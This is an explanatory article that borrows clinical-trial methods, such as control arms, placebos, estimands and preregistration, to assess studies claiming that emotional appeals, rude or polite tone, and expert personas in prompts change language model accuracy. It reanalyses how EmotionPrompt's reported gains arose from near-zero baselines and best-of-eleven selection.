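# Clinical trial methods for experiments on how prompts change language model behavior

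## How a clinical trial isolates an effect, and what a prompt experiment shares with it

A prompt experiment tests whether changing the text given to a language model changes what the model does. A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that takes in text and produces more text. Since about 2023, researchers have added emotional appeals, personas and distressing stories to prompts and reported that the models behaved differently. Many of those effects shrank or vanished when other researchers repeated the tests. Medicine has long had the same problem with drugs, and in more than seventy-five years of randomized trials, medical researchers have developed methods for testing whether a treatment has an effect. Some of those methods work for language models unchanged, some need to be adapted, and some don't apply.

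### One question, asked twice

Suppose a researcher sends a model a multiple-choice exam question, then sends it again with one sentence added at the end: "This is very important to my career." The sentence is one of eleven emotional additions that Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* and credited with improving performance, though *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that fixed emotional prefixes usually change average accuracy only a little. If the model gets the question wrong the first time and right the second, the researcher has still learned almost nothing about whether the sentence helped, because of how a model arrives at an answer.

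The prompt is the text that the model receives. In most products it includes a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the developer that the user usually does not see, followed by the user's own messages. All of this sits in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account at once, along with whatever the model has already written in the same conversation. Apart from what training left in the model itself, nothing outside the window bears on the answer. (Products with a "memory" get around this by copying notes from earlier chats into the window, which is a nuisance for experimenters.)

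At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the next word is chosen. At zero, the program always picks the most likely word. At 0.7, the setting that Li and colleagues used for ChatGPT, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. The model version also matters, because companies keep changing models without changing their public names. Li and colleagues therefore specify gpt-3.5-turbo (0613), where 0613 identifies a dated release.

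An answer is one draw from a range of possible answers. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) formally defines the output as a random variable whose distribution depends on the model, the prompt, the decoding settings (such as temperature) and the particular case. A wrong answer followed by a right one may therefore be two draws from the same distribution, and sending the plain question twice could have produced the same change.

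### What each part of a trial rules out

The same problem arises when a patient takes a pill and gets better, and trialists deal with it by designing the study to rule out other explanations. ICH, the body in which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common standards, sets out the rules for choosing a comparison group in *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), known as E10. Its guideline on statistics, E9, dates from 1998, and the American regulator, the FDA, publishes it as guidance. Trialists also have a checklist for reporting trials, called CONSORT. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) present the current 30 items in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. They settled on these items after surveying about 300 statisticians, trial investigators, clinicians, editors and patient representatives.

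Colds go away without treatment, so a trial of a cold remedy needs a control group, drawn from the same population and followed over the same period, to show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. A model's scores can likewise change even if the prompt has no effect, because outputs vary from run to run and the company may have made changes since the last test. A researcher who compares this month's score for an emotional prompt with last year's published score for the plain prompt is using what trialists call a historical control, which ICH considers usable only in unusual circumstances.

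A control group helps only if it resembles the treated group. If doctors give the new drug to their healthier patients, the drug will look good even if it does nothing. Confounding is a difference between the groups, other than the treatment, that also affects the outcome. Random assignment removes it by balancing the groups, on average, even on characteristics nobody thought to measure. The people enrolling patients must also be unable to predict the next assignment. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that trials that hid the assignment sequence poorly, or didn't describe clearly how they hid it, produced larger estimates of the treatment effect.

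Prompt researchers can avoid confounding more easily, since they can put every question through every arm (an arm is one of the conditions under comparison). The main confounder in their work is the difficulty of the question, and *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) separates it from the effect of the prompt by observing each question under several prompts. In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), the treatment is politeness. The researchers classified each prompt as polite or not, generated a counterpart of the opposite kind, sent both to GPT-4-Turbo at the same time and compared the lengths of the responses. Sending the pair together also prevents an unannounced model update from affecting only one arm. The rewriting can still introduce confounding if the polite version states the task more clearly.

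According to ICH, an identical-looking placebo without the drug controls for everything except the drug's pharmacological action. This includes spontaneous change, the effect of being in a trial and the subjective side of diagnosis, as well as the improvement that comes from believing one has taken a drug, which is what most people think placebos are for. The term "active control" has two meanings. Drug regulators use it for a treatment already known to work. Behavioral researchers use it for a comparison that matches the treatment in length, position and form but lacks the ingredient under test, and this is the meaning that suits prompts.

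Blinding means keeping people from knowing who received what. Hopewell and colleagues credit its first scientific use to Benjamin Franklin, who exposed mesmerism, a fashionable cure of the time, as a sham by blindfolding people so that they could not tell when he was applying it. Patients who know that they have the new drug may report feeling better, and assessors who know may score them higher. The risk of bias is greatest for subjective outcomes such as pain and smallest for death. In a prompt experiment, the risk is higher when a person rates an essay for "empathy" than when a computer marks a multiple-choice answer. The label "double blind" does not reliably show who was blinded. A survey covering 200 trials with that label found 18 different combinations of people who had actually been blinded.

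In a crossover trial, each patient receives both treatments in turn, so the first may still be acting when the second begins. The FDA text of E9 describes this carry-over as the main difficulty with the design and calls for a washout, a gap long enough for the first effect to wear off completely. With a model, the researcher can instead open a new conversation with an empty context window.

Coincidence is harder to exclude, because any single comparison can come out positive by chance. A dose-response study gives different groups different doses. If the outcome climbs steadily as the dose increases from zero, coincidence is a less likely explanation, because several results would have to fall in the right order by chance. This is why E9 counts a dose-response relationship among the most convincing evidence that a treatment works.

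The last safeguard is registration. Before the first patient enters the trial, the researchers publicly commit to the outcome that will count, because with enough outcomes to choose from, one will look good. Hopewell and colleagues cite a comparison of 102 trials' protocols with their publications, which found that 62% had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome. They also report that checking the data at five interim points against the usual 5% threshold raises the false-positive rate to about 19%. Repeated checking is also a risk in prompt experiments, where a researcher can check the results fifty times in an afternoon.

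These methods guard against seeing an effect that doesn't exist, but a trial can also miss a real one. ICH uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Enrolling patients who would have recovered anyway is one thing that reduces it, because the drug has no room to help them. Similarly, if a model already answers 99% of an exam correctly, adding an emotional sentence to the prompt has almost no room to improve the score, so a null result is weak evidence that the sentence has no effect.

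### When there is no inert pill

Clinical psychology is in some ways a better model for prompt research than drug testing, because a talking therapy has no inert version. Without the technique, the patient still gets an hour of attention, a sympathetic hearing and a reason to expect improvement, any of which might help. Psychologists therefore use attention controls, which provide the time and contact without the supposed active ingredient, or compare the therapy with another therapy.

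Manual treatments raise the same difficulty, but the control can still be matched closely to the treatment. In a trial of osteopathic manipulation that Hopewell and colleagues cite as an example of good reporting, patients in both arms had six 45-minute sessions, two weeks apart. Every session opened with an interview about their pain and a full examination. Only the last part differed, with real manipulation in one arm and a sham in the other. Even a closely matched control can have effects of its own. In osteoarthritis trials, different placebos (oral, topical, injected into the joint) had different effects, so the choice of placebo changed how effective the real treatment appeared.

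Prompt experiments, like therapy trials, have no inert placebo, because any sentence added to a prompt changes the input from which the model computes its answer. Even a "neutral" sentence is a treatment that the researcher hopes is irrelevant.

Prompt experiments differ from trials in which chatbots treat human patients, where the person is the subject and the model is the therapy. In *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) plan to review the control conditions of those trials so that clinical researchers can find fair comparisons for an engaging chatbot.

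### Saying exactly what the experiment estimates

The question "Does emotion help?" is too vague to test, so trialists replace it with an estimand, the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an addendum to E9, describes an estimand by the treatment and its alternative, the population, the variable recorded for each patient, and the summary that turns those records into one comparison. It also distinguishes the estimand from the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the resulting number).

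For the exam question, an estimand might be the difference in the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all questions in this exam, between prompts that end with "This is very important to my career" and the same prompts without it, for gpt-3.5-turbo (0613) at temperature 0.7. If the comparison prompts instead ended with an unemotional sentence of equal length, the estimand would be different, so two studies that used different comparison prompts could report different numbers and both be right.

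The usual summary is the average treatment effect. Write Y(treated) for the outcome that a unit would have with the treatment, and Y(control) for the outcome that the same unit would have without it. Then

average treatment effect = mean of [Y(treated) − Y(control)]

where the mean runs over every unit in the population. A patient either takes the drug or does not, so one of the two outcomes always stays unobserved. Trialists get around this by comparing groups: under random assignment the difference between the arm averages estimates the average effect, as *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) sets out. A model lacks this limitation. A researcher can ask the same question in both forms, each in a fresh window, as often as the budget allows.

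Suppose an exam has four questions and the researcher runs each one twenty times per arm. With the emotional sentence the model answers correctly 18, 10, 4 and 20 times; without it, 16, 11, 4 and 20 times. The differences are +10, −5, 0 and 0 percentage points, and their mean is +1.25. That small average covers one question that improved, one that got worse and one that could not improve. (Whether these 160 answers amount to 160 pieces of evidence, or four, or one, depends on the unit of analysis.)

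Under the addendum, trialists should also plan for intercurrent events, which are events after treatment starts that affect whether a measurement exists or what it means, such as a patient switching drugs. With models, the obvious example is a refusal. If a distressing story makes the model refuse more questions, a researcher who drops the refusals is comparing different sets of questions in the two arms. Counting a refusal as a wrong answer keeps the sets the same but changes the estimand. Either choice is defensible if the researcher makes it before seeing the results.

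### The counterparts, and where they strain

| In a clinical trial | What it rules out or settles | In a prompt experiment | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Whom the result is about | The model, the question or the single run | **Strains: who is the patient?** |
| Random assignment | Confounding | Every question in every arm, with runs in random order | Good, often easier |
| Untreated control group | Change that would have happened anyway | The same prompt without the addition, on the same model version and dates | Good |
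| Placebo or attention control | Expectation and attention | Neutral text of the same length, position and form | **Strains: what is expectation?** |
| Blinding the patient | Biased behavior | A prompt with no hint of the experiment | Needs alteration |
| Blinding assessors and analysts | Biased scoring and analysis | Answers without arm labels | Good |
| Washout | Leftover effects | A new, empty context window | Good |
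| Dose-response | Coincidence | Repeated or stronger wording | **Strains: what is the dose?** |
| Registration | Selective reporting | A dated public plan before the first run | Good |

In medicine, the patient takes the drug, provides the outcome and belongs to the group to which the result applies. In a prompt experiment, these roles are split. The model receives the text, the outcome varies from question to question, and each run is a separate draw. A study of one model on a thousand questions can support a claim about that model on questions of that sort. For the claim that language models in general respond to emotion, the same study has a sample size of one, like a trial with one patient.

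Dose is harder to control, because text has no unit for it. A researcher can repeat the career sentence three times, but that also makes the prompt longer and odder. Raising the stakes from a career to a life adds new content as well as intensity. This difficulty exists even at a single dose. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that any change made in words is a compound treatment, which combines the intended variable with the wording that carries it, so "the effect of emotion" does not specify one definite contrast. The paper proposes testing whether the effect is larger than harmless rewording alone would produce. Activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the model's internal states at an adjustable strength, does allow a numerical dose, but the treatment is then no longer a prompt.

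Expectation can also affect a trial's result. A patient in a placebo-controlled trial knows that there are two arms and wonders which one they are in. A model in a fresh window receives the text of one arm and usually no sign that another exists, so this problem mostly goes away. But an emotional sentence can't be hidden the way a drug can be hidden in a capsule, because it can only work as part of the text the model processes. Models learn from human writing, in which people often try harder when someone's career is at stake. If a model answers better after a sentence saying that someone's career depends on the answer, it may be reproducing that pattern. A drug trialist would call this expectation and subtract it, but it may be the whole effect in a prompt experiment.

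## Emotional prompts: the original claims and the attempts to repeat them

In the best-known claim about emotion in prompts, Li and colleagues reported in July 2023 that adding an emotional sentence, a technique they called EmotionPrompt, improved language models' performance on a set of hard tasks by 115%. Researchers who have since tested for the effect have mostly found changes of a point or two in either direction, along with some large drops in accuracy when a prompt threatens or flatters a small model.

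### How a small gain became 115%

Li and colleagues compared treated with untreated prompts by running each task with its ordinary prompt, then with each of their eleven additions, which range from "You'd better be sure" to encouragement such as "Take pride in your work and give it your best." They used six models of the time (Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, Llama 2, BLOOM, ChatGPT and GPT-4) and 45 tasks. Of the tasks, 24 came from Instruction Induction, a collection of simple exercises such as giving the second letter of a word, and 21 came from BIG-Bench, a benchmark meant to be too hard for most models. Each task is a set of items, usually 100, so the study covers several thousand items.

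On BIG-Bench, 0 means random guessing and 100 means the performance of human experts. The researchers added their sentences to two kinds of prompt, one written by people and one generated by APE, a method that has a language model write the prompts. Averaged over the six models, the scores were:

| BIG-Bench prompts | No sentence | Average of the 11 sentences | Best of the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
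| Generated by APE | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The 115% appears to come from the last column. The best-of-11 score is 17% above the untreated score for human-written prompts and 213% above it for generated ones, and the mean of those two gains is 115%. (The same calculation on the four Instruction Induction comparisons gives 8.00%, which is the paper's other headline figure.)

Much of this comes from dividing by a number close to zero. A score of 2.39 is barely better than guessing, and a gain of five points triples it. Even with the best emotional sentences, the generated prompts scored lower than the plain human-written ones. Adding an emotional sentence to the human-written prompts raised scores by less than half a point on average, on a 100-point scale. On Instruction Induction without worked examples, the emotional sentences on average lowered the scores of three of the six models, including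 GPT-4, which fell from 80.75% to 78.96%.

### The best of eleven noisy scores

The rest of the inflation comes from picking the winning sentence after seeing the scores. Suppose that the sentences do nothing at all, and that a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right. Its true score is 50 with every sentence, but any single run will typically land about five points away from that. Eleven runs, one per sentence, might give

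42, 45, 47, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53, 55, 58.

The average is 50, which is correct. The best is 58, and a researcher who reports only the best sentence will announce a relative improvement of 16%. This is a typical result, because for eleven independent and roughly normal scores

expected maximum ≈ true mean + 1.59 × standard deviation

which here is 50 + 1.59 × 5, or about 58. Averaging over twenty such tasks doesn't remove the bias, since the researcher picks a winner in every task and each pick errs upward. Running the winning sentence again on new questions does remove it: the expected score drops back to 50.

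Real scores are less noisy than coin flips because a model answers many questions the same way every time. Some sentences may also really suit some tasks. Part of the gap between 10.61 and 11.92 could therefore be real, though the design gives no way to tell how much. There are reasons for doubt. The career sentence did best on Instruction Induction but poorly on BIG-Bench. The long addition that did best on BIG-Bench mentions the user's career, but it also asks for a confidence score and a brief explanation. Another of the eleven asks for a confidence score and has no emotional content.

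Selection had its most striking effect on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Li and colleagues scored the answers for both truthfulness and informativeness, since a model can avoid falsehoods by giving no information. They report average improvements of 19% and 12%, which match the percentage-point gains from choosing the best sentence for each model, separately for each measure. For ChatGPT, the sentence that produced the most informative answers (94%) also produced the least truthful ones (61%, against 75% with no sentence). Averaged over all eleven sentences in the same data, truthfulness rose by about 3 points and informativeness fell by about 5.

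They also had 106 people rate GPT-4's answers to 30 open questions, and reported that the emotional prompts did 10.9% better on average. That figure isn't inflated by a near-zero baseline. But GPT-4 produced only one answer per question in each arm, so the evidence about the model is 30 pairs of answers, no matter how many people rated them.

### The 2024 replication

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff reported the first of these attempts to repeat the finding in September 2024, in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* They first reanalyzed the original numbers, using the average result across the sentences instead of the result for the best one. This gave a relative gain of 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% across all the benchmarks, and they accused the original researchers of cherry-picking.

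Their recalculation matches only the rows for human-written prompts. Adding the generated prompts raises the overall figure to about 3.6%, which is still small. On BIG-Bench, though, the emotional sentences on average more than doubled the score of the generated prompts, mostly because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Choosing the best of the eleven sentences can't explain a gain in the average, so something did improve there. Almost any extra sentence may help a bad prompt.

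Vaugrante and colleagues then ran a test in June 2024. They picked 750 questions by hand, 150 from each of five reasoning benchmarks, after finding that many benchmark items had errors or missing information. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, all at temperature 0, and added one randomly chosen emotional sentence to each question. Accuracy rose by 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = .74). The largest gain for a single model on a single benchmark was 8.7%, for the smaller Llama 3 model on commonsense questions, and that was not significant either (p = .16). Of the five prompting techniques they tried, only repeating the question gave a significant benefit, and only for the Llama 3 models.

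The replication also has weaknesses. It tested the general claim on new questions and mostly new models, so a failure could mean that the effect never existed or that newer models no longer show it. It also used the lowest temperature, where a gain was least expected because Li and colleagues found that emotional sentences helped more as temperature rose. On the easiest of the five benchmarks, the models were already close to perfect, which left little room for improvement.

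Choosing an emotional sentence at random for each question avoids the best-of-eleven problem and suits the claim that such sentences help in general, but it is a poor test of any particular sentence. Vaugrante and colleagues used ten sentences, after dropping "Are you sure?" because models tended to answer it instead of doing the task. If only the career sentence worked, about a tenth of the questions would have received it, so the measured average effect would have been about a tenth of that sentence's real effect.

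The chi-squared test also discarded information. Each model answered the same questions with and without the emotional sentence, but the test treated the two sets of answers as if they came from unrelated questions. Suppose a model gets 600 of 750 questions right in both arms and 100 wrong in both. Of the other 50, it gets 35 right only with the emotional sentence and 15 right only without it. An unpaired test compares 635 correct answers with 615 and gives p = .17. McNemar's test, which uses only the 50 questions where the result changed, gives p = .005. An unpaired test can therefore miss a modest effect that a paired test would detect.

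One criticism from Vaugrante and colleagues was wrong. They faulted the original study for testing "a total of 45 tasks", as though each task were a single question.

The replication makes a large general benefit from emotional sentences very unlikely, because an average improvement of even 8% would have been hard to miss with six models and 750 questions. But a p-value of .74 can't establish that the sentences have no effect.

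### Politeness, rudeness and threats

By 2025 much of the attention had moved from emotional appeals to tone. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question." It tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 100 times in each condition, and counted how many questions each model got right every time, at least 90% of the time, or more than half the time. One of the six comparisons between the two prompts was significant, a difference of 6.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini on the loosest standard. Removing a routine instruction about how to format the answer had a larger effect, lowering scores on the strictest standard by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o mini.

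The two wordings sometimes produced very different scores on individual questions. GPT-4o's score was over 60 points higher with one wording on one question, and over 60 points higher with the other wording on another. These gaps are partly a result of picking the extremes from 198 questions. But if the 100 runs were independent draws, chance alone would typically produce a largest gap of only around 20 points. Wording therefore does seem to change the answers to particular questions, but in unpredictable directions that cancel out over the whole test.

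In *Mind Your Tone* (October 2025), Dobariya and Kumar reported that GPT-4o answered more accurately when prompts were rude, contrary to most earlier work on courtesy. They had ChatGPT's research tool write 50 multiple-choice questions and the answer key, then put a prefix in one of five tones before each question. The very rude prefixes included "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o scored 80.8% with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones. The difference was highly significant, but it amounts to two questions out of 50. The significance tests compared ten runs of the same questions, so they show that the gap was repeatable on those 50 questions, but not whether rudeness would help on others.

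Two months later, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tried the same kinds of prefix on 1,446 questions from six subjects, with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They compared the tones question by question, which is the right way to analyze paired data. Rude prompts mostly did slightly worse. Of 54 comparisons within individual subjects, four were significant at the 5% level without correction for multiple tests, and chance alone would produce two or three. The largest of the four was a 3.2-point drop for Llama on philosophy questions when the prompt was rude.

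Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, then ran a 50-question test again, apparently with the same questions, in February 2026. It used the same design and nominally the same model:

| Tone | GPT-4o accuracy, 2025 report (%) | GPT-4o accuracy, February 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Polite | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Neutral (no prefix) | 82.2 | 80.4 |
| Rude | 82.8 | 80.6 |
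| Very rude | 84.8 | 82.6 |

Scores no longer rise steadily as prompts go from polite to rude. The gap between the two extremes has shrunk from 4 points to 0.4, and neutral prompts, which used to score in the middle, now score lowest.

The same paper contains the strongest evidence that tone can matter. Dobariya and Kumar also tested 570 questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, with a flattering prefix and a threatening one ("If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you"). Compared with no prefix, threats lowered accuracy by 2 points for GPT-4o, about 7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 11 for ChatGPT-5-nano, but raised it by 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flattery lowered Flash Lite's accuracy by more than 10 points. Both of Flash Lite's drops remained statistically significant by a wide margin in McNemar's test across questions, after correction for multiple comparisons.

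These drops are too large to dismiss as noise, but their cause is unclear. The researchers suggest that tone changes how much a model reasons about a question, and that hostile prompts trigger safety training. They call the first idea speculative, and they could not look inside the models to check either. The scoring could also be a cause. It treats a reply with no letter the same as a wrong letter, so a model that responded to the threat instead of the question would appear to get worse at the exam.

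### Emotion again, in 2026

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, from April 2026, is the broadest test of emotional prefixes so far. Its prefixes express the user's feelings, whereas the 2023 sentences mostly encouraged the model or raised the stakes. For each question, the researchers had GPT-4o write a short sentence expressing each of six emotions (happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise), such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" They placed each sentence before its question and ran three models at temperature 0 on questions from six benchmarks.

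Most of the changes were close to zero, and stronger wording made little difference. On grade-school mathematics, for which the paper gives figures for four models, the largest change from a prefix was a loss of 1.8 points, while paraphrasing the question lowered scores by 1.3 to 7.8 points. The spread was widest on SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, but an emotion that helped one model could hurt another. Feelings may matter more in a question about people than in one about arithmetic, but a user can't do much with an effect whose direction is inconsistent.

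Machine-written emotion might have been too artificial to work, so the researchers also had four graduate students write prefixes. Qwen3-14B scored about the same on 219 medical questions with either kind. The students wrote more mildly than GPT-4o did ("I'm frustrated by this ethical dilemma in medical practice", compared with "I am absolutely furious about this situation!"), so the prefixes differed in intensity as well as authorship. With only one model and 219 questions, the comparison could easily have missed a difference of a point or two.

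Some studies still report a benefit. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, found that encouragement raised the accuracy of GPT-4o mini from 0.91 to 0.93 and that joy raised it slightly less. They ran no significance tests. The baseline scores they list beside the various emotions range from 0.89 to 0.93, even though none of the baseline prompts contained added emotion. This variation is larger than the effect of any treatment.

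*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports that polite prompts raised the quality of answers by up to 11%. The study scored 22,500 responses from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish on qualities such as clarity, depth and readability. This is a different estimand from accuracy, and politeness could well affect the style of an answer without making it more correct. The 11% is also a maximum, and the best tone depended on the language and the model. In Spanish, the best tone was assertive.

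### Choosing an emotion for each question

If emotional wording helps on some questions and hurts on others, choosing the emotion separately for each question might improve results. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* introduces EmotionRL, a program that does this. The researchers ran the language model on each training question once with each of the six emotions and recorded which answers were correct. They then trained a small network to predict which emotions were likely to produce a correct answer, based on a numerical summary of the question's meaning. For a new question, the network picks one emotion and the language model answers once. On five benchmarks, EmotionRL matched or beat the average of the six fixed emotions, and its gains over using no emotion were more reliable.

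This could be personalized treatment, like giving a drug only to the patients who respond to it, or it could repeat the best-of-eleven mistake. If the researchers had picked the best emotion for each question after seeing the answers, they would have found a gain even if all six emotions did nothing. They avoided this by training the network on one set of questions and testing it on another. Lucky answers in the training set may skew the network's choices, but that luck doesn't carry over to the test questions.

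The comparison still doesn't show personalization. Suppose that happiness leaves accuracy at 80% and each of the other five emotions lowers it to 78%. The average fixed emotion then scores 78.3%, and a network that picks happiness for every question beats that average without matching emotions to questions. A better baseline would be the single emotion that did best on the training questions. The researchers would fix both that emotion and the network before the test, run both on the same unseen questions, and compare them question by question. If the network did better, that would show that the best emotion depends on the question.

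Even then, emotion might not be the cause. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, "Please" and "I order you to" made differences of more than 60 points on single questions, and neither phrase is very emotional. To test this, the same network could learn to choose among six neutral sentences. If the gain were as large, it would come from the language model's sensitivity to wording in general.

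### What the untreated arm cannot settle

Even after these tests, *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (June 2026) cited EmotionPrompt as having demonstrated that emotional prefixes can substantially change performance. Its experiment includes a scrambled version of the emotional text to separate the effect of the words from the effect of their meaning. No matter how many questions are used, comparing prompts with and without an emotional sentence can only show that adding the sentence changed the score, not whether the emotion, the wording or the extra length was responsible.

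When Dobariya and Kumar ran their 50-question tone test in 2026, very polite and very rude prompts both beat neutral ones on GPT-4o by about two points, and both differences were statistically significant at the usual threshold. The neutral prompts had no prefix, so the only thing the two winning tones clearly share is an extra sentence. On the 570 MMLU questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher with each of the six tones than with no prefix, and ChatGPT-5-nano scored lower with each. These differences may be partly a response to tone and partly a response to having any text before the question. The study had no arm with a bland sentence of the same length to separate the two effects.

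## Persona prompts: what the comparisons found

A persona prompt is an instruction to a model to answer as a particular kind of person, often in one sentence such as "You are an expert in physics." Users have shared such prompts since 2023, and many companies begin their system prompts with "You are a helpful assistant." Some persona experiments include an arm that the tone experiments lacked, in which the prompt contains a sentence of the same kind with nothing useful in it.

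The claim that personas "work" can mean three things, which call for different measurements:

| Claim | What tests it | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| A persona makes answers more accurate | Scoring answers against a key | Failed as a general claim |
| A persona changes style, priorities or values | Blinded ratings, format checks, refusal rates | Held up, with costs |
| A persona makes the model a faithful stand-in for that kind of person | Comparison with what such people know and choose | Held up for voice, mostly failed for knowledge and choices |

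### Better-liked answers

The best-known early claim comes from Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*. For each instruction, they had GPT-3.5 write a paragraph describing a suitable expert, then answer the instruction with that paragraph placed before it in the prompt. GPT-4 served as an LLM judge (a model that scores other models' outputs) on 500 instructions. It rated the expert answer better 48.5% of the time and the plain answer better 23% of the time. They randomized the order of the two answers and deleted giveaway openings such as "As a physicist", so the judge had no obvious sign of which arm an answer came from.

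But they didn't score the answers against a key. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and a judge may prefer longer answers.

The descriptions also gave the model information beyond an identity. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three sample descriptions to imitate. One accompanies the instruction to list five possible effects of deforestation, and it contains a complete answer, mentioning habitat loss, greenhouse gas emissions, reduced water quality, soil erosion and the emergence of diseases. A model that receives such a description can copy from it, whether or not being called an environmental scientist affects its response.

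When Vaugrante and colleagues tested expert personas on the 750 questions they had used for emotional sentences, accuracy rose by an average of 1%, which was not significant (p = .21). They note that developers' documentation had come to recommend expert personas for accuracy. Their finding counts against that advice, which grew out of the original paper. It doesn't contradict the paper's own result, because a judge can prefer answers that are no more accurate.

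### Picking from 162 roles

Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, tested 162 roles, including banker, dentist, mother, best friend and "AI language model". In the first version, from November 2023, they used three models that were small even then and reported that adding a role improved performance by at least 20% over the bare question. For the revised version, retitled *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, they ran nine models from four families on 2,410 factual questions and found no average gain. Most roles made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. The models, prompt templates and questions all changed between versions, so it's hard to say which change removed the gain.

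Matching the role to the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, helped by about 0.4 percentage points in the revised study.

Accuracy rose much more when the researchers looked at the answers first and then picked the best of the 162 roles for each question. As with the best of the eleven emotional sentences, such a gain can appear even if roles do nothing. Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of getting a hard question right, whatever its role, and that its 162 answers are independent. The chance that at least one of them is right is

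1 − 0.95¹⁶² ≈ 99.98%

so choosing the best role afterwards turns a question that the model nearly always gets wrong into one that it nearly always gets right. On a new question, the winning role's chance is 5% again. (Real answers overlap a lot from role to role, so the actual inflation is smaller.)

Zheng and colleagues examined whether the right role could be picked in advance. They trained programs on 70% of the questions to predict a suitable role from a question's text, then tested them on questions held back from training. Most selection methods barely beat a random choice of role, and for the Qwen model they did worse. Yet the program that predicted roles for Qwen scored 0.77 out of 1 for identifying successful roles, probably because a strong model gets most questions right in most roles. Predicting that a given role will succeed is then easy but doesn't help in choosing between roles.

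### Names and favorite colors as placebos

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, first worked out what a persona ought to do. They started from the difference

advantage of a persona = accuracy with the persona − accuracy with no persona

and set three requirements. An expert in the subject should have an advantage of zero or more. Irrelevant attributes shouldn't matter, so even the worst-scoring persona in a set of irrelevant ones should have an advantage of zero. Relevant attributes should show, so accuracy should rise with a persona's education, its degree of specialization and the closeness of its field to the question. For this last requirement they used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair of personas comes out in the expected order and −1 if every pair is reversed.

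One comparison tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families at temperature 0. The 27 tasks covered factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, with 21,575 questions in all.

Expert personas met the first requirement on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert, but tasks with no significant change counted as meeting it. The best result came from Llama 3.1 70B with a moderately specialized expert chosen for each question, which significantly improved 37% of tasks and significantly harmed none. With highly specialized experts, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many. Averaged over all models and tasks, the specialized personas, which a model wrote after receiving the question, brought a significant gain, while simple handwritten ones ("You are an expert in biology") did not.

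Those specialized personas have the same flaw as the deforestation example. One sample persona, for a question about remainders, is an expert in modular arithmetic, which gives away the method. Another task requires the model to answer from a passage that contradicts real-world facts. Its sample persona is an expert in using information from text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is close to the task's scoring rule. Some of the gain probably comes from hints like these.

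For the second requirement, the researchers used twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") and six favorite colors ("Your favorite color is green"). These are placebo personas because they describe who the model is supposed to be but contain nothing relevant to a physics question. If they change accuracy, some of an expert persona's effect may come from having any persona at all.

Irrelevant personas, such as names and colors, did change performance, usually for the worse. The worst name or color had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Taking the worst of several scores exaggerates the harm. If personas made no difference and each had a 2.5% chance of a significant drop by luck, the worst of twelve independent names would show one on about 26% of tasks, and the worst of six colors on about 14%. Luck could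 therefore account for the low end of the range but not the high end. A regression using the average effect of the irrelevant personas also showed significant drops. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

This affects how to read the results for experts. Suppose a model scores 70% with no persona, 68% with a favorite color and 70% as a math expert. The expert persona does no better than no persona, but it scores two points higher than the placebo because the expertise makes up for the two points lost by adding a persona. The comparison with no persona is useful to a user deciding whether to add the sentence, while a researcher asking whether models respond to expertise needs the comparison with the placebo.

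The color sentence is an imperfect placebo. It is a strange thing to put before an algebra problem and may itself lower accuracy, which would make the persona look better than it is. An expert in the wrong field is a closer match, since only the name of the field changes. Luz de Araujo and colleagues included such experts and found that accuracy rose by 0.2 points with each step from an unrelated field to a related one to the right one, or about 0.4 points in total. Zheng and colleagues found the same difference between the right and wrong fields with a mostly different set of models. Models seem to respond to the expertise itself, but the effect is too small for most users to notice.

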